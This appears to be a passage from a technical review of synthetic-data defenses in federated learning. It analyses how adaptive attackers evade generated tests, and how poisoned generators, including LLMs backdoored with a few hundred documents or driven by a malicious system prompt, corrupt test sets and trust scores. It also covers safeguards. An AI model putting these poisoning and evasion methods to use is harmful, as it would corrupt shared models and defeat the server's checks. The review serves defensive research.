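An attacker who knows the defense can often produce similar test data. If the server uses a public image generator, the attacker can download it and guess prompts from the class names, which every client knows. GAN-Filter trains its generator using the current global model, which the server also sends to participating clients, so a malicious client can train a similar generator. FedFG sends clients the generator itself. Seed data are harder to copy, but an attacker may hold similar data. In *Fake or Compromised?*, the attacker trains a diffusion model on data from a few compromised clients and uses the output to craft updates for many fake clients. That attack targets aggregation rules such as the median, not tests on synthetic data.

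A backdoor attacker gains little from such a copy because a clean test already misses the backdoor, but an untargeted attacker gains much more. An untargeted attacker needs a model that is wrong on real data but right on the test. This is impossible if the two look the same, but if the model can distinguish generated images from real ones, the attacker can train it to classify only the generated ones correctly, as Odunlami and colleagues did with their classifier. Their classifier was not averaged with honest clients' models, so it is uncertain how much damage this method would do in federated learning.

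Visual realism therefore matters more here than it does for ranking honest clients, because an attacker can recognize the test by the generator's artifacts. Attackers can even get honest clients rejected. Suppose seven honest clients score 0.85 on the generated images and three attackers, trained on similar images, score 0.99. The mean is 0.89, so the mean rule rejects all seven honest clients and accepts only the attackers. Clustering has the same result if the server keeps the group with the highest-scoring client. The server could also reject unusually high scores, but the attackers could then aim for 0.86, which would still keep the mean above 0.85.

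Secret prompts offer limited protection. They hide details such as the animals' postures and surroundings, but all the images still come from the same generator and share its artifacts. An attacker can train on images from many different prompts instead of guessing the secret ones.

Generating new images each round prevents the attacker from memorizing a leaked test set. It doesn't help if the attacker has learned the generator's style, since a model trained on 10,000 images from a generator will usually do about as well on the next 10,000.

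Mixing generators is more promising if the attacker lacks one of them. Suppose a malicious model spots 58% to 92% of the images from an unfamiliar generator, as Khan and colleagues' classifiers did, labels 90% of those correctly, and gets the rest wrong. It would score between 0.52 and 0.83 on that generator's images. An honest model scoring 0.90 would be easy to distinguish from a malicious one scoring 0.52, but not from one scoring 0.83.

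A few secret real images would be better still, because an untargeted attacker can't submit an update that does well on them without giving up the attack. But many servers have no such images, and none of these measures detects a backdoor.

### Tests against attackers who adapt

The threat model for GAN-Filter allows attackers to know the defense, but Zafar and colleagues tested only standard attacks and left adaptive ones to future work. Yang and colleagues tested the 2023 version of FilterFL against two stealthier backdoor attacks, one that divides the trigger into parts and another that hides the backdoor in parameters that change little during training. Attack success on CIFAR-10 stayed below 3%, but neither attack was designed to evade a generated trigger.

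An attacker who knew FilterFL's confidence threshold of 0.5 could train its model to give triggered images a probability of 0.45 for the target label and about 0.06 for each of the other nine classes. The model would still predict the target label, but with confidence below the threshold. Averaging with honest models might weaken the backdoor too much for it to work, but only an experiment could show whether it does.

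Tusar and Sazid tested an attacker designed to evade RepGuard. The attacker planted the backdoor while keeping its model's internal features on clean data close to the global model's. Attack success was 0.39, compared with 0.40 for the standard attack, and barely changed when the attacker put more weight on evasion. Against FLTrust, this attack did worse than the standard one, at 0.45 compared with 0.58.

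Tusar and Sazid conclude that imitating honest features interferes with planting the backdoor. But results varied so much between the six runs that the difference for RepGuard has a standard error of roughly 0.14, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the attacker. They also acknowledge that their attacker is weaker than recent ones that vary the trigger or use none.

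## Poison inherited from the generator's own training data

If the generator that makes the test data was trained on an attacker's data, the test data could be poisoned too. The test can then score a backdoored model higher than a clean one, rather than just missing the backdoor as a clean test can.

An attack that starts with web pages succeeds only if the poisoned pages get into the generator's training data, the generator reproduces the poison in response to ordinary requests, and the resulting examples raise a malicious client's score above the honest clients' scores. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately, and the second, reproducing the poison, is the least reliable.

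### Poisoned web pages

Large image datasets are cheap to poison. LAION-400M, for example, consists of about 400 million captions with links to pictures, which users download themselves. In a split-view attack, the attacker buys expired domains that the dataset links to and puts different pictures at the old addresses. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M (40,000 pictures) this way at about $60. The captions stay the same, so the attacker needs domains whose captions already name the class it wants to poison.

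A small number of poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a language model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. A hundred such documents were not enough, but with 250, every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German.

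However, these backdoors respond to a phrase in the prompt. A server that asks for movie reviews would not include the phrase, so it would get normal reviews.

### From the generator to its samples

Many backdoored image generators also behave normally until someone triggers the backdoor. The attack in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2022) uses a pattern in the starting noise as its trigger, and the generator's FID remains competitive with that of clean models. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (2024) uses a trigger prompt and reports that poisoned and clean versions of Stable Diffusion produce similar images when it is absent. A server chooses its own noise and prompts, so it is unlikely to trigger either backdoor when generating its test set.

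Other poison appears without a special prompt. *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (2023) trained Stable Diffusion on pictures that had a trigger and the wrong caption. Ordinary prompts then produced some pictures that didn't match the prompt. The trigger was also more common in the generated pictures than in the training pictures for the same prompt.

*TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator designed to contaminate synthetic datasets. The attacker trains it and publishes it on a model-sharing site, so they don't need to poison web pages. When a user requests one particular class, some of the images show a different class and contain a small magenta square. The table shows how often this happened when the generator filled in part of an existing picture. The last column converts this rate into a share of a test set with equal numbers of each class.

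| Dataset | Classes | Affected images in the poisoned class | Share of a balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 28.5% | 2.9% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 22.3% | 0.5% |
| US and Canadian traffic signs | 40 | 2.7% | 0.07% |

Other classes were almost entirely clean. On CIFAR-10, the generator's FID was only 0.22 higher than a clean generator's, so a server that relied on FID would not detect the poison. A faster sampling method lowered the CIFAR-10 rate from 28.5% to 18.0%.

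Poisoned images can also have correct labels. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained generators on CIFAR-10 after adding a trigger to every picture of one class, and the generators reproduced the trigger in that class. Classifiers trained on equal numbers of real and generated images had attack success rates of 63% to 99.6%, depending on the trigger, compared with 14% to 76% when only half of the class's pictures had the trigger. An attacker who controls 0.01% of a web dataset could hardly poison such a large share of a common class.

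Stable Diffusion was harder to poison. Simple fine-tuning on pictures of golf balls with a trigger gave an attack success rate of only 2.5%. Lu and colleagues explain that the model's earlier training makes it resistant to small new patterns, and that compression and denoising tend to blur them. With a sturdier trigger and a modified training loss, they raised the rate to 46.5%.

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* that ordinary poison rarely spreads from a model's training data to the text it generates. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on data with 2% poison, then had it answer ordinary requests. In most tests, fewer than 0.5% of the answers contained the poison, and the highest figure was 1.1%. They attribute this to how rarely people ask about the poisoned subjects, which came up in at most 0.24% of the requests in the datasets they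 examined.

Liang and colleagues then designed poison that spreads by inserting it into answers on unrelated subjects, right after common phrases that many words can follow. The poison often appeared in more than half of the model's new answers. A server requests examples for its own task, so an attacker who knows the task might not need this technique. These experiments did not test whether a model would produce wrongly labeled examples for a classifier.

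Poisoned web pages are a possible but unreliable way to corrupt a test set. A malicious generator that the server downloads is a more serious threat, because its creator controls all the training data.

### The first studies in federated learning

Three papers from one research group were the first to directly study poisoned synthetic data in federated learning. Their attacker manipulates a language model's instructions, not its training data. The server uses the synthetic data to train models, never to test clients.

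Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning*, used a malicious system prompt (instructions that precede the user's requests) to make GPT-4 add the meaningless word "cf" to some positive movie reviews and label them negative. For images, GPT-4 wrote prompts that made DALL-E produce pictures of dogs playing with tennis balls, labeled as cats. The server trained the initial global model on 10,000 synthetic examples, and the clients then trained it on clean data for 50 rounds.

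The backdoor survived this training. Attack success was above 99% on movie reviews, 94–99% on news topics and 74–79% on CIFAR-10. Models trained without poison already misclassified 11–42% of the triggered movie reviews, so the movie figure overstates the backdoor's effect. On news topics, attack success was only about 7% when one client among 100 was malicious, because that client took part in few rounds. The paper gives the poisoned share as 20%, but the system prompts for text in its appendix specify 10%.

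The paper assumes that the server obtains an open-source language model with the malicious system prompt already in place, but an operator who runs a downloaded model can normally read and change this prompt. The attack seems more plausible if the server uses a compromised online service or a tampered program that adds instructions to its requests.

*Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2023) studies clients whose models have different designs, so the server can't average them. The clients instead train on a shared synthetic dataset and repeatedly move their predictions on it toward the group's average. If that dataset is poisoned, every client learns the backdoor, and the repeated updates reinforce it. When data was divided unevenly among clients, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 84% with 50 clients and 87% with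 five. On news topics, it was 72% with 50 clients but 20% with five. Most experiments used a 20% poisoning rate, but on evenly divided CIFAR-10 data, a 5% rate still gave a success rate of about 75%.

Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, used poisoned data both to train the initial model and to combine the clients' models in every round. Attack success on images ranged from 82% to 96%. Seven existing defenses gave too little protection. Most of them, including Krum and limits on update length, look for abnormal client updates, but every client trained on clean data. Pruning inactive neurons after training still left attack success above 60% on images.

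In separate tests on CIFAR-10, attack success faded to about 10% when only the initial training data contained poison. When only the data for combining models contained poison, it took 40 rounds to reach 80%. The fading in the first test seems to conflict with the 2023 experiment with tennis balls, where attack success on CIFAR-10 remained at 74–79%. One possible reason is that only 15 of 100 clients trained in each round of that experiment, so the model received less clean training. The triggers were also different.

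### When a poisoned test favors the attacker

A simple calculation shows what could happen if the server used such data to score clients. Let $p$ be the share of test examples that contain the trigger and have the attacker's label. An honest model has accuracy $a$ on the clean examples. It usually gives the triggered examples their true label, which the test counts as wrong, so its score is about

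$$S_{\text{honest}}=a(1-p)$$

A malicious client's model with the same backdoor has accuracy $a'$ on the clean examples and gives the attacker's label to a share $s$ of the triggered ones:

$$S_{\text{malicious}}=a'(1-p)+ps$$

The malicious model scores higher if $ps>(a-a')(1-p)$, which is the same as

$$p>\frac{a-a'}{s+a-a'}$$

With $a=0.90$, $a'=0.88$ and $s=0.95$, the threshold is 0.02/0.97, or about 2.1%.

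| Poisoned share of the test | Honest model | Malicious model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.900 | 0.880 |
| 1% | 0.891 | 0.881 |
| 2.1% | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 5% | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.720 | 0.894 |

Just above the threshold, the malicious model's lead is much smaller than the normal variation between honest clients. At 20%, its lead is 17 points, so a server that splits the scores into two clusters and keeps the better one would accept the attacker and reject every honest client.

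The 2.9% share from Aiken and colleagues' CIFAR-10 generator is just above the threshold, while the shares for traffic signs are well below it. But if the server checks each class separately, the relevant share is the 28.5% within the poisoned CIFAR-10 class. On that class, an honest model would score 0.64 and the malicious one 0.90.

A backdoor that causes a smaller loss of accuracy also requires less poison. With the accuracy loss and attack success from Yang and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 experiment, the threshold falls to about 0.6%.

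This requires the client's backdoor to use the same trigger and label as the generator's. If the client uses a different trigger, $s$ is close to zero and the malicious model stays behind at any value of $p$. A match is very unlikely by chance, but whoever published the generator can plant the same backdoor through a client. Other attackers could look for the trigger in the generator's output. The server might also destroy a small trigger by accident, since shrinking an image from 512 to 32 pixels across reduces an 8-pixel square to half a pixel across.

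Correctly labeled triggers have much less effect on accuracy scoring. If every image in one of ten classes contains the trigger, the honest model still classifies about 90% of those images correctly, and the malicious model perhaps 95%. The honest model still scores higher overall, at 0.90 against 0.887.

### A backdoor in the reference update

If FLTrust's root dataset comes from a poisoned generator, the reference update is roughly

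$$g_0=(1-p)\,c+p\,b$$

where $c$ is the average training step on clean examples and $b$ the average step on triggered ones. The second term can be large even when $p$ is small. Once the model classifies clean examples well, they produce only small steps, while triggered examples produce large ones until the model learns the backdoor.

Take a model with two parameters, where $c=(1,0)$ and $b=(0,5)$. An honest client sends (1, 0), and a malicious client sends (1, 1), which includes a step toward the backdoor. Each client's trust score is the cosine between its update and the reference update.

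| Poisoned share of the root data | Reference update | Trust in honest client | Trust in malicious client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 5% | (0.95, 0.25) | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 20% | (0.80, 1.00) | 0.62 | 0.99 |

With nine honest clients and one malicious client, 20% poison raises the backdoor's part of the global update from 5% to 11% of the size of the clean part.

FLTrust leaves the reference out of the average, so only a malicious client can introduce the backdoor. But BR-DRAG and RepGuard mix the server's update into the result. In the example with 20% poison and BR-DRAG's $c=0.5$, the reference would make up 19% of each honest client's new update. The global model could then learn the backdoor even if every client were honest.

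Correct labels don't prevent this, since Lu and colleagues' classifiers learned the backdoor from correctly labeled images. But those classifiers trained for 100 epochs, while FLTrust's server trains only briefly in each round. The training in Li and colleagues' 2024 experiment was closer to FLTrust's, with five iterations per round, but the server applied the results directly to the global model. The effect on trust scores could therefore be weaker than these attack success rates suggest.

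### Ordinary bias and label errors

Web data contain many wrong captions that no attacker planted. If a share $p$ of the test labels is wrong in ways unrelated to any client's model, the two scores become about $a(1-p)$ and $a'(1-p)$. With 5% errors, scores of 0.90 and 0.88 fall to 0.855 and 0.836, so the honest model stays ahead. Deliberate poison is more harmful because the attacker can train a model to give the same wrong answers as the poisoned test labels.

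Systematic errors and bias can still lower the scores of honest clients with unusual data. More specific prompts can help, but they may not remove a backdoor tied to the whole class.

If most web pictures of a bird species come from one photo agency, the generator may learn to add the agency's watermark to its images of that species. A reference model trained on those images could then associate the watermark with the species, and an attacker could use the watermark as a trigger without having poisoned the generator.

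### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to look at the images. In the poisoned CIFAR-10 class, a random sample of ten images would include at least one magenta square about 97% of the time. If the poison makes up 2.1% of the test set and is spread across all classes, the server needs to check 142 random images for a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned image. An automatic label check with CLIP could remove many of the poisoned images, because they don't match their labels. Neither method is reliable against a faint trigger in a correctly labeled image.

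Counting repeated words would reveal a text trigger like "cf" if it appeared at the end of a tenth of the reviews. Liang and colleagues tested a detector that looks for sudden jumps in how unpredictable the text is. It caught 87% of samples with poison at random positions but also flagged 14% of clean ones. When they chose the positions carefully and had a language model write linking text around the poison, the detector caught only 29%. The linking text also made the poison spread less, so attackers have to balance avoiding detection against spreading the poison.

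The server can compare the clients' scores on images from independent generators. If one generator's test set is 20% poisoned, honest clients in the earlier example score 0.72 on it and 0.90 on a clean set of equal quality, a gap the server should easily notice. With 2.1% poison, the gap is only about two points, and ordinary differences between generators could cause a larger one. The generators may also share poison if they come from the same base model or learned from the same web images. None of the three federated studies tested this safeguard.

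Provenance records show where a generator came from, who fine-tuned it and which data it used. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, lets the server check that it has the version the publisher released. This protects against someone replacing the file, but not against a malicious publisher. Hashes of a web dataset's original pictures could expose a split-view attack, though they would also flag harmless changes such as resizing. To guard against a malicious system prompt, the server needs a record of the full instructions the language model received.

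A small set of real examples can expose heavy poisoning. An accuracy of 0.90 measured on 100 real images has a standard error of three percentage points, which is small enough to make the 18-point gap at 20% poison obvious, but not the two-point gap at 2.1%. Even a large gap wouldn't prove that someone had poisoned the generator, since unrealistic images can also cause one.

The server can also try to repair the global model. Bi and Li did this by limiting the model's internal activations, and tested the limits against synthetic training data that was 20% poisoned. Attack success fell from 82–96% to 2–23%, and accuracy dropped by less than five points. The limits were less effective against backdoors from malicious clients, where attack success remained at 22–41%. The limits also don't correct the clients' scores, so a server that kept using the poisoned test could still reject honest clients.
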